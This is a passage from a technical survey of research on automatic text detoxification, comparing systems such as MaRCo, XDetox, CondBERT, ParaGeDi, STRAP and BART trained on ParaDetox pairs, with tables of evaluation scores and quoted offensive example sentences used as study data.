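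Human judgments support MaRCo more strongly. Hallinan and colleagues took 75 sentences from each test set and each matching development set, and asked three crowdworkers which of two rewrites was less toxic. The workers chose MaRCo's rewrite over CondBERT's 2.2 times as often as the reverse, and over ParaGeDi's 1.9 times as often. Their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa was 0.575, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). MaRCo's lead was larger on the two collections of microaggressions than on DynaHate.

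These workers could recognise an insinuation. To qualify, they had to pick the less toxic rewrite in at least five of six trial pairs, and none of the six original sentences contained a rude word. One original was "When I look at you, I don't see color". One rewrite just reordered it, and the other, "When I look at you, I get distracted", avoided the insinuation only by changing the subject. The main task asked about toxicity and let workers flag bad grammar, but it didn't ask whether a rewrite kept the meaning, so a system could win by discarding what the writer meant.

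MaRCo did less well on open rudeness, where CondBERT's simple word weights worked better than MaRCo's two specially trained language models. Lee and colleagues ran MaRCo on 10,000 toxic comments from Jigsaw, and it lowered the average Perspective score from 0.738 to 0.294. CondBERT lowered it to 0.199. On J, a score that also counts similarity and fluency, CondBERT got 0.49 and MaRCo 0.39.

### What the rewrites removed

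Hallinan and colleagues introduce MaRCo with an example in which it changes "You'll be fine! Just talk like a white person" to "Just talk like a good person". In their view, this removes the racial bias and keeps the rest of the meaning. The rewrite no longer mentions race, but it still implies that the listener's normal way of talking is a problem. It also adds a moral judgment by implying that good people don't talk that way. If the listener belongs to a minority and the speaker doesn't, the original insinuation may still be easy to infer.

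The second example is "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton", a joke about slavery. "Cotton" is on no list of offensive words, and both CondBERT and ParaGeDi left it in. MaRCo changed the ending to "pick all that up". This is the best evidence that disagreement between models can detect harm in a word that is harmless on its own, because the offence here depends on the combination of "pick" and "cotton". The rewrite removes the reference to slavery along with the point of the sentence, but it keeps the dialect, which the writer may have used as part of the mockery.

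MaRCo deleted the word "black" from "Ugh, I hate living here. There's so many black people around", another sentence in which the insult is the whole message. The result insults nobody, but it turns a complaint about Black neighbours into one about crowding. A moderator who published it under the writer's name would hide the racist statement and attribute to the writer an opinion they never expressed.

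Several more of MaRCo's rewrites follow the same pattern:

| Original | MaRCo's rewrite |
|---|---|
| "All these Orientals are the same." | "All of these things are the same." |
| "I just don't like gays and that is my choice" | "I just don't like the idea and that is my choice" |
| "It is totally valid to say that black people are inferior" | "It is totally fair to say that some people are wrong." |

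Each time, MaRCo removed the name of the group. One likely reason is that toxic comments in the training data mention these groups more often than non-toxic comments do, so the anti-expert gives their names a higher probability than the expert does. If so, MaRCo may be reacting to the mention of a group more than to the belittling of it. Testing it on friendly sentences about the same groups would help to settle this, for example by checking whether it also removes "black" from "I love living here, there's so many black people around". Hallinan and colleagues rewrote only sentences already known to be toxic, so their results can't answer the question. They warn that detoxification may suppress the speech of marginalised groups, because toxic and non-toxic meaning are hard to separate.

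Some of MaRCo's rewrites reverse the claim, as CondBERT's did. For example, MaRCo changed "Your brother is such a girl!" to "Your brother is such a great guy!" Others work well, such as its rewrite of a student's complaint that exams "suck", which ended in a hashtag that used "gay" as an insult. The insult was separate from the rest of the message, so MaRCo was able to delete the hashtag and keep the complaint.

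### Changing only the masking step

A poor rewrite from MaRCo could come from masking the wrong word or from filling the gap badly. Lee and colleagues separated these two steps in XDetox, which keeps MaRCo's models for filling gaps but uses a toxicity classifier to choose which words to mask. Dale and colleagues had used the same classifier in ParaGeDi.

XDetox needs a toxicity score for each token, but a classifier gives one score for the whole sentence. XDetox gets the token scores with DecompX, a method for explaining a neural network's decisions. Each layer of the classifier mixes information from all the tokens. DecompX tracks how much each token contributed to every mixture, through to the output, and so divides the final toxicity score into contributions from individual tokens. XDetox masks the tokens whose contribution exceeds a threshold. In "An ugly life for an ugly man", it masks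 "ugly" both times.

A token's contribution in XDetox, unlike the distance in MaRCo, depends on which word is in the text. If "brilliant" replaced "stupid", it would contribute little, so XDetox would be unlikely to mask it.

XDetox also adds a final reranking step, which generates three candidate sentences and keeps the one whose tokens have the lowest total contribution to toxicity. Lee and colleagues tested the system with and without this step, which shows what the new masking achieved alone. The table again shows average Perspective scores on the test sets.

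| Test set | Before rewriting | MaRCo | XDetox without reranking | XDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggressions.com | 0.258 | 0.141 | 0.110 | 0.105 |
| Social Bias Frames | 0.342 | 0.178 | 0.147 | 0.139 |
| DynaHate | 0.555 | 0.261 | 0.209 | 0.197 |
| Jigsaw | 0.738 | 0.294 | 0.200 | 0.189 |

The original sentences score slightly lower here than in MaRCo's tests, probably because Google kept updating Perspective, so only numbers from the same table are comparable. On the microaggressions, the new masking lowered the score from 0.141 to 0.110, and reranking lowered it further to 0.105. In all four collections, the masking accounts for roughly 80% to 90% of XDetox's advantage. It also kept more of the original wording. BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases, rose from 0.748 to 0.779 on the microaggressions. MaRCo evidently masked some words unnecessarily and missed others that raised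 the score.

Part of the gain may come from tuning, since Lee and colleagues chose a masking threshold for each collection but left MaRCo's at 1.2. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because Perspective and the classifier inside XDetox were both trained on Jigsaw's comments. Crowdworkers preferred XDetox to each of the three older systems on both toxicity and fluency in every collection, but never in more than 59% of judgments.

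Hallinan and colleagues had argued that language models capture subtle toxicity better than classifiers do. XDetox's Perspective scores weaken that argument, but they are weaker evidence about the harm itself, because XDetox's rewrites of subtle insults have the same faults as MaRCo's. Lee and colleagues present as a success the rewrite of "It's okay, he won't bother you. He doesn't like black girls", in which the second sentence became "He doesn't like to talk to girls". The rewrite removes the mention of race but now says the man avoids all girls. XDetox also changed "Bisexuality doesn't exist" to "It doesn't matter!", which is still dismissive, and turned a complaint that diversity had "ruined" the country into praise for diversity. The masking was reasonable in each case, but the replacements changed the claim.

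### A toxic model beside a larger one

More recent systems can instruct a language model to rewrite a text politely, which makes the expert unnecessary. *Detoxification for LLM* keeps only the anti-expert, a small model trained on DynaHate, and combines it with an instructed model. Before each token, the system measures how far the two models' predictions differ. As the difference grows, it penalises more of the tokens that the toxic model favours, and penalises them more heavily.

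To test the rewritten texts, the researchers used them to train GPT2-XL, an older language model, and had it continue each of a set of prompts 25 times. When a model with 3 billion parameters did the rewriting, guided by instructions alone, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic was 48%. Adding the toxic model lowered this to 26%. With a rewriting model of 7 billion parameters, adding the toxic model had almost no effect on toxicity, perhaps because the larger model already followed the instructions well, and slightly lowered the quality of the text. The toxic model had only half a billion parameters, so a larger one might still help.

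### When the right words are known

Better masking can't help if changing a few words isn't enough. Park tested this by giving the language model the harmful words in each text, so it didn't have to find them. Human annotators had highlighted these words in half of the texts. The 31 judges still preferred the free rewrite for 39 of the 60 texts and the narrow edit for 15, with no clear winner for the other six.

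Almost all of the gap came from texts that Park had classed as mild, where free rewriting won 26 to 1. Among those classed as strong, which included hate speech, the narrow edit won 14 to 13. Park had not checked the two classes independently and used a single 7-billion-parameter model, so the exact ratio may not hold for other systems.

The failures resemble those of MaRCo and CondBERT. Given "You're a fucking waste of space", the model removed the obscenity and left "You're a waste of space". Given "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak", it replaced "dumb" with "thoughtful", which turned the criticism into praise and made the second half absurd. The free rewrite of the same sentence, "Next time, consider your words more carefully", shares almost no words with the original but keeps the rebuke.

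## Translation and paraphrase of the whole sentence

A system that writes a new sentence, instead of filling gaps in the old one, can drop an insult and rearrange the rest. Machine translation systems write new sentences too, but they usually learn from sentences paired with their translations, and researchers who wanted to turn toxic English into non-toxic English had no such pairs. Some trained a model to convert between the two styles without them. Others started with a translator or paraphraser that was not designed to remove toxicity, and either hoped that rewriting would remove the rudeness or added a way to remove it.

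### Offensive and inoffensive English as two languages

Melnyk, dos Santos and Padhi built the first detoxification system in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018). They treated offensive and inoffensive English as two languages and trained one encoder-decoder to translate in both directions. The model receives a sentence and a label for the target style. Training reduces several penalties, called losses, at once.

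The reconstruction loss applies when the label matches the sentence's existing style. The decoder should then return the input, and the loss grows as the decoder gives the original words a lower probability. This teaches the model to write sentences and keep their content, but with this loss alone, the model could copy every input whatever the label.

The classification loss discourages the model from copying an offensive sentence unchanged. A classifier that trains alongside the model estimates the probability that the rewritten sentence is inoffensive, and the loss increases as that probability falls. With this loss alone, the model could rewrite every insult as the same harmless phrase.

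The back-transfer loss discourages stock phrases. The model translates its inoffensive version back into offensive English, and the loss measures how badly it recovers the original. A stock phrase carries no information about the original, so the model can't recover the original from it. Another loss trains the classifier on real labelled sentences, and a further one penalises the model if the classifier doesn't label the back-translated sentence as offensive.

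Melnyk and colleagues collected sentences from Twitter and political discussions on Reddit, and used an existing classifier to sort them into offensive and inoffensive. This gave them about 59,000 offensive training sentences from Twitter and 224,000 from Reddit, along with millions of inoffensive ones. They compared their system with a general style-transfer system from 2017.

| Data | System | Classified as inoffensive | Content preservation | Perplexity |
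|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 2017 system | 87.66% | 0.894 | 93.59 |
| Reddit | Melnyk and colleagues | 99.54% | 0.933 | 115.75 |
| Twitter | 2017 system | 95.36% | 0.891 | 90.97 |
| Twitter | Melnyk and colleagues | 99.63% | 0.947 | 162.75 |

The new system removed more of the offensive language and kept more of the content, but its higher perplexity indicates less natural sentences. Melnyk and colleagues attribute this to a frequent mistake in which the model replaces an obscenity with the same word almost everywhere. For example, "big" is acceptable in "What a big circus this is", but not in "what big century are you living in?" or "you 're big pathetic". The back-transfer loss may make this mistake more likely, because a fixed substitute makes the original easy to recover.

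Removing parts of the system on the Twitter data showed that its aims compete. Perplexity rose to 197 without attention, the mechanism that lets the decoder use each word of the input, and to 258 without the back-transfer loss. Removing both raised perplexity to 752, by far the worst result, and lowered content preservation to 0.876, but it also gave the best style accuracy, with the classifier accepting 100% of the outputs.

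Another weakness of the accuracy figures is that the same classifier sorted the training sentences and graded the rewrites. Melnyk and colleagues considered this necessary for a fair and consistent comparison. But their model was trained on that classifier's labels, so a score of 99.6% mainly shows that the model learned what the classifier accepts. If the classifier missed some kind of insult, it would label that insult inoffensive in the training data and miss it again when grading. No human readers rated the outputs.

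Melnyk and colleagues say that unsupervised style transfer can handle offensive text only when changing or removing a few words is enough. They expect their model to fail on implicit bias, where people use ordinarily harmless words to offend. So although the system generates every word anew, it mostly does what a word-replacement system does.

### A pretrained model and a single vector

The 2018 system learned English from scratch on short posts. In *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers* (2021), Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues started instead with T5, an encoder-decoder already trained on a large amount of text. They trained it further on Civil Comments, a collection of 2 million comments from about 50 news sites. They scored each sentence with a toxicity classifier and kept only those above 0.9 or below 0.1, which left about 90,000 toxic and 5.7 million civil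 sentences.

Their system, CAE-T5, learns the two styles by repairing damaged sentences and has no classifier inside it. Training hides or replaces 15% of a sentence's tokens at random, and the model must restore the original with the help of a label, "toxic" or "civil". Because the model can't simply copy the damaged sentence, it has to learn which words suit the label. Under a second loss, similar to back-transfer, the model rewrites a sentence in the other style and must then recover the original from the rewrite.

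Laugier and colleagues also removed the decoder's access to the individual input tokens, because that access tied the output too closely to the input. Their encoder condenses the whole sentence into a single vector (a list of numbers), and the decoder works from that vector. The model can then reword more freely, but details can get lost.

Laugier and colleagues read 100 rewrites and found invented content in 34% and unnecessary additions in 17%. Longer comments led to more invention. The model also reversed opinions, turning "the most idiotic post i have ever read" into "the most important thing i have read". Laugier and colleagues attribute the reversals to the training data, in which toxic comments tend to be negative, so the model learns to replace attacks with support instead of polite disagreement. Some rewrites worked, such as one that turned a commenter's order to "stop being ignorant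 and lazy" and read about the subject into a request to be "a little more informed about it".

Crowdworkers rated rewrites of 100 toxic comments, and a rewrite counted as a success if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for style, fluency and content. CAE-T5 succeeded on 13%, compared with 5% or 6% for each of four other systems. It did much better on the automatic scores. Laugier and colleagues combined average style accuracy, similarity and perplexity into one number, on which CAE-T5 got 0.466 and rewrites by people got 0.404. Civil comments picked at random got 0.311, higher than a serious competitor, which got 0.242. The random comments scored this well because they had perfect style accuracy, even though they had almost no relation to the input. Krishna and colleagues designed J to remove this weakness.

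The human rewrites were hard to obtain. Laugier and colleagues asked five people to rewrite each of 500 toxic sentences, but only 427 of the 2,500 answers were usable rewrites. Some workers did the task badly, and some sentences contained only insults or threats, which left nothing to rephrase.

### Style transfer as paraphrase

Krishna and colleagues argued that a change of style should produce a paraphrase, and they built their system, STRAP, around one. Its method has three steps:

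1. A paraphraser rewrites every sentence in a collection with a distinctive style, such as Shakespeare's plays. The paraphrases should have the same meaning but less of the style.
2. A second model, the inverse paraphraser, learns to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. It thereby learns to add the style.
3. To transfer a new sentence, STRAP paraphrases it and passes the result to the inverse paraphraser for the desired style.

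This method turned the tweet "yall kissing before marriage?" into the Shakespearean "And you kiss'd before your nuptial?" The text collections don't have to contain paired sentences, because the paraphraser creates the pairs.

The method depends on how much style the paraphraser removes, so Krishna and colleagues trained it on paraphrases that differed greatly from their originals. They started with 50 million pairs and discarded those that shared too many words, had much the same word order or differed in meaning, which left 75,000. In a test on sentences in 11 styles, a classifier recognised the style of 88.9% of the originals but only 42.5% of the paraphrases. A classifier retrained on paraphrases recognised the style of 65.8% of them, so traces of the style survived.

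STRAP worked well on formality and Shakespeare, and paraphrasing new sentences was essential. Without that step, the share of outputs with the right level of formality fell from 67.7% to 27.5%. But the paraphraser could lose content, as when it turned a machine made of "little straws of carbon" into one "made of straw".

Krishna and colleagues did not test STRAP on toxic text. When Dale and colleagues did, only 29% of its outputs were non-toxic, compared with 15% for an ordinary paraphraser based on T5. A paraphrase can change formality or period style without affecting the message, because these styles consist of many small choices, such as contractions, spelling and word order. But an obscenity or insult has a meaning of its own, so a faithful paraphraser may keep it. STRAP's second step may not remove it either, because an inverse paraphraser for non-toxic text learns from non-toxic sentences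 and their paraphrases, which contain few examples of rude words being replaced.

### Why a round trip weakens style

Round-trip translation is another way to get a paraphrase. The first translator must keep the meaning, but many features of the original wording have no counterpart in the other language. On the way back, the second translator chooses its own words, usually common ones. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) uses a round trip through Japanese to separate the characteristic phrasing of AI-written text from its content.

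Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues (2016), in *Personalized Machine Translation*, found that machine translation weakens traces of a speaker's gender by an amount that depends on the languages. They trained classifiers to guess the gender of speakers in the European Parliament from grammatical patterns and small words such as "also" and "very". Accuracy fell from 77.3% on English passages to 60.1% after machine translation into French, where chance would give 50%. From French into English, it fell much less, from 81.4% to 77.6%.

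*Style Transfer Through Back-Translation* (Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2018) built on that work by using translation to change style. The system translates an English sentence into French and encodes the French version. A separate decoder for each style, trained with feedback from a classifier, then writes the English output from this encoding. The paper applied the system to the writer's gender, political slant and sentiment, but not to toxicity. One decoder changed "i thank you, rep. visclosky" to "i'm praying for you sir", replacing a phrase typical of comments to Democratic politicians with one typical of comments to Republicans.

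Prabhumoye and colleagues chose French because translation between English and French is good. They predicted that a more distant language, such as Chinese, would remove more of the style but produce worse sentences. Dale and colleagues' experiment with toxic comments fits that prediction. They used Google Translate to translate the comments into French or Igbo and then back into English. Igbo is a Nigerian language with far less text for training translation systems.

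| Round trip | Style accuracy | Content similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through French | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Through Igbo | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

Translation through French removed the toxicity from only 6% of the sentences. Igbo raised this to 37%, but similarity and fluency were poor, which suggests that many insults disappeared through translation errors. Dale and colleagues conclude that better translation systems detoxify less. A good translation replaces an insult with an equivalent because the insult is part of the message.

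If so, the method should work less well as translation improves. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents translation systems for 1,600 languages, compared the toxicity of texts before and after translation and found that both the new systems and existing ones reliably preserved it. Large language models with safety training may behave differently. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that they sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, in which case a round trip would produce no rewrite.

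Insults without rude words may be less likely to survive translation. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), a study of Singapore's informal English, warns that implicit or context-dependent toxicity may be lost. Round-trip translation might therefore remove an insinuation, but only by accident, and it could remove harmless content in the same way.

### Round trips as a source of training pairs

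A round trip can still be useful for making training data. In *RT-SFT*, Liu and Koehn (2026) sent non-toxic sentences through German and Chinese and trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to recover the originals. This is STRAP's design with a translator as the paraphraser and a much larger model for the second step. They tested the model on 150 sentences from ParaDetox, a collection of toxic comments with polite versions written by people. A classifier accepted up to 93.5% of the outputs, compared with 79.2% for the same model given only instructions and examples.

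The version with the highest accuracy overlapped less with the human rewrites. It scored 17.9 on BLEU, compared with 21.4 for the model with instructions and examples and 20.0 for the unchanged toxic sentences. Unchanged sentences score well on BLEU because the human writers usually changed only a few words.

Liu and Koehn also tested putting the input sentence through round-trip translation before the model rewrites it. This raised accuracy from 73.1% to 84.2% when the target was Shakespearean English, but only from 90.2% to 91.2% for detoxification, a difference they consider too small to interpret. Their explanation is that a toxic sentence and its polite version differ by a small change of vocabulary, so the translation has little style to remove.

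### How ParaGeDi steers a paraphraser

Although plain paraphrasing had failed, Dale and colleagues kept the paraphraser in their second system, ParaGeDi, because it preserves meaning, and added a separate model that steers it away from toxic words. The steering method comes from *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), which used it to control what a language model writes after a prompt.

The obvious way to steer would be to ask a toxicity classifier about each possible next word, but with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens this would take 20,000 runs for each word of the output. Krause and colleagues instead use a small language model that has learned to write in two styles, according to a label. One run with the label "safe" gives the probability of every possible next word in safe text, and one run with "toxic" does the same for toxic text. Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into the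 probability that the text is safe. If the two styles are equally common to begin with,

P(safe | text) = P(text | safe) / (P(text | safe) + P(text | toxic)).

ParaGeDi multiplies this by the paraphraser's probability. For each candidate y for the next word,

score(y) = P(y | input, output so far) × P(safe | output so far, y)^w.

The first factor comes from the paraphraser, which uses the toxic input, and the second from the style model, which uses only the new sentence. The exponent w is greater than 1, which strengthens the style model's influence. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives probabilities.

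Dale and colleagues illustrate a step with the input "cmon man, the article was complete trash!" ParaGeDi has written "Man, the article was a whole" and needs the next word. Among the candidates are "trash" and "mess", with these probabilities:

| Candidate | Paraphraser | Style model, "safe" | Style model, "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| "mess" | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

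The paraphraser alone prefers "trash". Suppose that the words written so far are equally probable in safe and toxic text, so that they don't affect the result. The probability of "safe" is then 0.01/0.06 ≈ 0.17 with "trash" and 0.06/0.09 ≈ 0.67 with "mess". If w is 1, the scores are

"trash": 0.05 × 0.17 ≈ 0.008
"mess": 0.03 × 0.67 ≈ 0.020

With only these two candidates counted, "mess" now has a probability of 71%. If w is 2, the scores are about 0.0014 and 0.0133, and the probability of "mess" rises to 91%. The sentence keeps its criticism in milder words because the paraphraser generated both candidates as ways to express it.

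The formula is an approximation because ParaGeDi leaves the input out of the second factor. Strictly, the probability that the output is safe should depend on the input as well as on the output so far. Dale and colleagues admit that the omission isn't fully justified, but it lets them train the two models separately, with the paraphraser trained on ordinary paraphrases and the style model on unpaired toxic and non-toxic sentences. The models only have to divide text into the same tokens. However, the style model can't measure how far a safer word departs from the original meaning. Only the paraphraser can penalize that departure, and a large w weakens the penalty.

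### Keeping the steering under control

Several additions limit the damage. The most important is an upper bound on the probability of "safe". Suppose that w is 5 and the style model gives a plain word a probability of 0.60 and an effusive one 0.99. Raising both to the fifth power favors the effusive word by about 12 to 1, which could outweigh the higher probability the paraphraser gives the plain word. With an upper bound of 0.60, both words get the same factor, so the paraphraser's probabilities determine which ranks higher. A toxic word with a probability of 0.10 still gets a heavy penalty. The bound thus lets ParaGeDi avoid toxic words without favoring effusive words over plain ones. A lower bound limits the penalty in a similar way.

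ParaGeDi also adds a small constant to the style model's probabilities. Otherwise, a word that is extremely rare in both styles could look very safe because of a tiny difference between its two probabilities.

Finally, ParaGeDi produces ten candidate sentences with beam search, which extends several promising beginnings at once. A toxicity classifier called the reranker then picks the least toxic candidate. Dale and colleagues removed these features one at a time:

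| Version of ParaGeDi | Style accuracy | Content similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| No upper bound | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Exponent w set to 1 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| No beam search | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| No added constant | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| No reranker | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Without the upper bound, almost every output was non-toxic, but similarity fell by nearly half as the model began to invent content. With w at 1, the paraphraser had too much influence, and 44% of the outputs remained toxic. The reranker made no difference to J because it raised style accuracy but lowered similarity.

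### Twelve systems compared

Dale and colleagues ran ParaGeDi, CondBERT and ten other systems on the 10,000 sentences from Jigsaw's comments that their classifier scored as most toxic. Besides the systems already described, they tested two variants of Li and colleagues' 2018 method. One puts markers from a similar non-toxic sentence into the original, and the other returns the similar sentence instead. They also tested DLSM and SST, which are general style-transfer systems that write the whole sentence, and GPT-2, a language model they trained on 200 toxic sentences with polite versions they had written by hand.

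| System | Method | Style accuracy | Content similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondBERT | Replaces words | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| ParaGeDi | Steered paraphrase | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Mask and Infill | Replaces words | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Li and colleagues, template | Replaces words | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Li and colleagues, retrieval | Returns another sentence | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
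| DLSM | Rewrites the sentence | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | Learns from 200 pairs | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| STRAP | Paraphrases twice | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Igbo | Round-trip translation | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| T5 | Plain paraphrase | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| SST | Rewrites the sentence | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| French | Round-trip translation | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

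The two leading systems use opposite methods but have the same J. Both combine a pretrained model that produces fluent text with a separate signal that penalises toxic words. DLSM and SST have low fluency because they lack such a pretrained model and their decoders were trained on a fairly small set of comments. Plain paraphrasing and translation through French produce fluent sentences that are still toxic, since neither method penalises toxic words.

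The retrieval system's fifth place shows that a system can do well on J while rarely preserving the input's meaning. The system returns somebody else's comment, which is fluent and polite, and still beats seven systems that try to rewrite the sentence. Its similarity score of 0.33 is low, but not low enough to cancel out its other scores.

Dale and colleagues then removed incoherent inputs and had five researchers in language processing judge how the three systems with the highest J rewrote 200 sentences. Three of the five rated each rewrite as bad, partly acceptable or fully acceptable on each aim. The first four columns of the table give the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last gives the share of rewrites that all three raters found fully acceptable on every aim.

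| System | Style accuracy | Content similarity | Fluency | J | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaGeDi | 93.4 | 64.8 | 91.3 | 55.3 | 20% |
| CondBERT | 91.0 | 63.9 | 86.4 | 50.5 | 14% |
| Mask and Infill | 75.3 | 59.1 | 62.1 | 27.3 | 1.5% |

ParaGeDi and CondBERT both clearly beat Mask and Infill. Between the two, only the difference in fluency was statistically significant, so the ratings are not enough to conclude that ParaGeDi is better overall. Both systems did worst at preserving content, which was also where the raters agreed least (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). The higher-scoring system produced a fully satisfactory rewrite only one time in five.

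### Editing words or regenerating the sentence

The scores hide how differently the two systems fail. CondBERT leaves more than 80% of the tokens unchanged, so its mistakes are mostly confined to the words it replaces. ParaGeDi can change anything. Dale and colleagues' sample outputs show the advantages and dangers of each method:

| Original | CondBERT | ParaGeDi |
|---|---|---|
| "its a very stupid name !" | "its a very . . . strange . . . name !" | "It's a very strange name!" |
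| "smoke a fag" | "smoke a great deal" | "smoke a cigar" |
| "do some research before you make a fool of yourself" | "do some research before you make a bigger picture out of my life" | "Do a bit of research." |
| "i was such an asshole" | "i was such an emotional mess" | "I was an ad." |

In the second example, ParaGeDi kept the sense of smoking tobacco, which CondBERT lost. In the third, CondBERT had to replace "fool" within the original sentence, with absurd results. ParaGeDi dropped the whole clause, which a system that only replaces words can't do. This lost the warning but kept the advice.

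The last example shows a failure peculiar to ParaGeDi, which often replaces a rude word with one that looks similar. It also turned "stop behaving like fascist thugs" into "Stop looking at fascism". One likely reason is that ParaGeDi writes in tokens, which can be parts of words. If the paraphraser starts a rude word and the style model penalises the next token, the highest-scoring continuation may be an ending that makes a different word.

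Regeneration can also change the inoffensive parts of a sentence. One rewrite turned a commenter who called himself "a rookie pilot" and said he would never have done something so stupid into someone who had "been a pilot for a while". CondBERT kept the word "rookie" and changed "stupid" to "wrong". Preserving the other words may matter more than fluency in a text full of names, numbers or technical claims. A free rewrite is more likely to work when the insult is part of the sentence's grammar, as the judges in Park's 2026 experiment found with mild texts.

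Dale and colleagues estimate that ParaGeDi conveys the meaning more or less adequately in half of cases. Sometimes it does this by leaving words out. It changed "start there first you idiot!" to "Let's start there first", which loses only the insult. It also changed "why we gotta have this miscegenation crap ?" to "Why do we need to have it?" The new sentence drops the obscenity and the word for relationships between races, but it still objects to something, and anyone who has read the rest of the discussion could work out what.

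## Paired examples and large language models

A model trained on pairs of toxic and polite sentences can learn to soften a sentence without changing what the writer meant, which CondBERT and ParaGeDi often failed to do. In *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) built the first large English set of these pairs by paying crowdworkers to write the polite versions. They also built a smaller set by searching existing paraphrases for such pairs.

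### How crowdworkers wrote the pairs

Logacheva and colleagues took 7,000 toxic sentences each from Jigsaw's comments, Reddit and Twitter. They chose sentences of 5 to 20 tokens that a classifier scored above 0.8, and put each one through three tasks:

1. Three workers rewrote the sentence so that it no longer sounded offensive but kept its meaning. A worker could instead answer "I can't rewrite the text" and give a reason.
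2. Workers compared each rewrite with the original and judged whether the two meant the same.
3. Workers judged whether the rewrite still contained insults or swear words.

Three to five people answered each question in the second and third tasks. A statistical method gave more weight to workers who often agreed with others, and only answers with confidence above 90% counted. The writers earned money only for rewrites that passed both checks, or for a "can't rewrite" answer that another worker also gave. No experts took part, which kept the cost to about $812 for 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences.

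Although the instructions didn't ask for small edits, the writers made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average. Deleting or replacing common swear words accounted for 28% of the edits to Reddit sentences and 22% of those to Twitter sentences, but only 3% of those to Jigsaw comments, where swear words were less often the source of the offence. Some writers went too far and replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms.

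For the smaller set, the researchers searched ParaNMT, a collection of about 50 million English paraphrases produced by machine translation. They looked for pairs with a similarity between 0.65 and 0.8 in which a classifier labeled only one sentence as toxic. Below that range, the sentences often differed in meaning, and above it, they were usually both toxic or both harmless. The search found 500,000 pairs. Workers checked 6,000 of them and approved 1,393, so an approved pair cost about as much as a newly written one.

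### What training on pairs improved

Logacheva and colleagues trained BART on each set and compared the results with the unsupervised systems on 671 new sentences. Language researchers also judged 200 of the outputs as good or bad on each aim. The last four columns give the share they judged good.

| System | J | Non-toxic | Keeps meaning | Fluent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting swear words | 0.46 | 78.5% | 44.5% | 36.5% | 21% |
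| CondBERT | 0.62 | 93.5% | 25% | 61.5% | 15% |
| ParaGeDi | 0.62 | 93% | 41.5% | 87% | 37% |
| BART, 1,393 ParaNMT pairs | 0.55 | 75% | 70.5% | 96% | 50% |
| BART, ParaDetox pairs | 0.68 | 83% | 92.5% | 96% | 76% |

BART trained on ParaDetox had a modest lead on J but a very large one with human readers, nearly all of it from preserving meaning. The model left more toxicity in place than CondBERT or ParaGeDi did, but it had learned how people soften a sentence without reversing its meaning. For a comment that the economies of Venezuela and Iraq were "still shit", CondBERT wrote that they "still exist today", ParaGeDi that they were "still intact", and BART that they "are still bad".

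The test favoured BART somewhat, because the test sentences had gone through the same selection as the training pairs, and the researchers had removed any that nobody could detoxify. But BART also beat both unsupervised systems in human evaluation when it was trained on the 1,393 ParaNMT pairs, which came from a different source. Without this training, BART mostly copied its input.

With only 1,000 ParaDetox examples, which would cost about $70, BART matched CondBERT and ParaGeDi with a J of 0.62. Human judges did not evaluate the model trained on this smaller set.

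### Extending the pairs to other languages

For *MultiParaDetox*, Dementieva and colleagues translated the three tasks and ran them in Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. The yield depended on the source of the toxic sentences. The Ukrainian sentences were tweets containing obscene words, and 2,122 of 2,700 got an accepted rewrite. Many of the Spanish sentences came from a hate-speech dataset, and only 337 of the 720 Spanish sentences got an accepted rewrite. This raised the cost per sentence to $0.40, compared with $0.18 in Ukrainian.

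They then trained mBART, a multilingual relative of BART, on the new pairs. Its J was 0.492 in Russian and 0.511 in Ukrainian, compared with 0.349 and 0.095 for CondBERT. The result was less clear in Spanish, where mBART scored 0.239 and a prompted LLaMA model scored 0.269, although the researchers describe LLaMA's Spanish output as random text.

Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, added pairs in German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese, this time using small teams of native speakers instead of crowds. Together with the earlier collections, the dataset covered nine languages with 1,000 pairs each, 400 for training and 600 for testing. The first multilingual TextDetox competition, held in 2024, used these pairs. The three leading systems in its automatic ranking all used mT0, a multilingual encoder-decoder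 trained further for the task.

One way to avoid collecting pairs in every language is to translate a comment into English, detoxify it with the ParaDetox model and translate the result back. Another is to translate the English training pairs once and train a model on them in the target language. The table compares both methods with simpler ones on J. This version of J replaces the fluency score with a measure of how many short letter sequences a rewrite shares with a human-written one, so its values are not comparable with those above.

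| Language | Unchanged copy | Deletion | Through English and back | Trained on translated pairs | GPT-4 with examples | Human rewrites |
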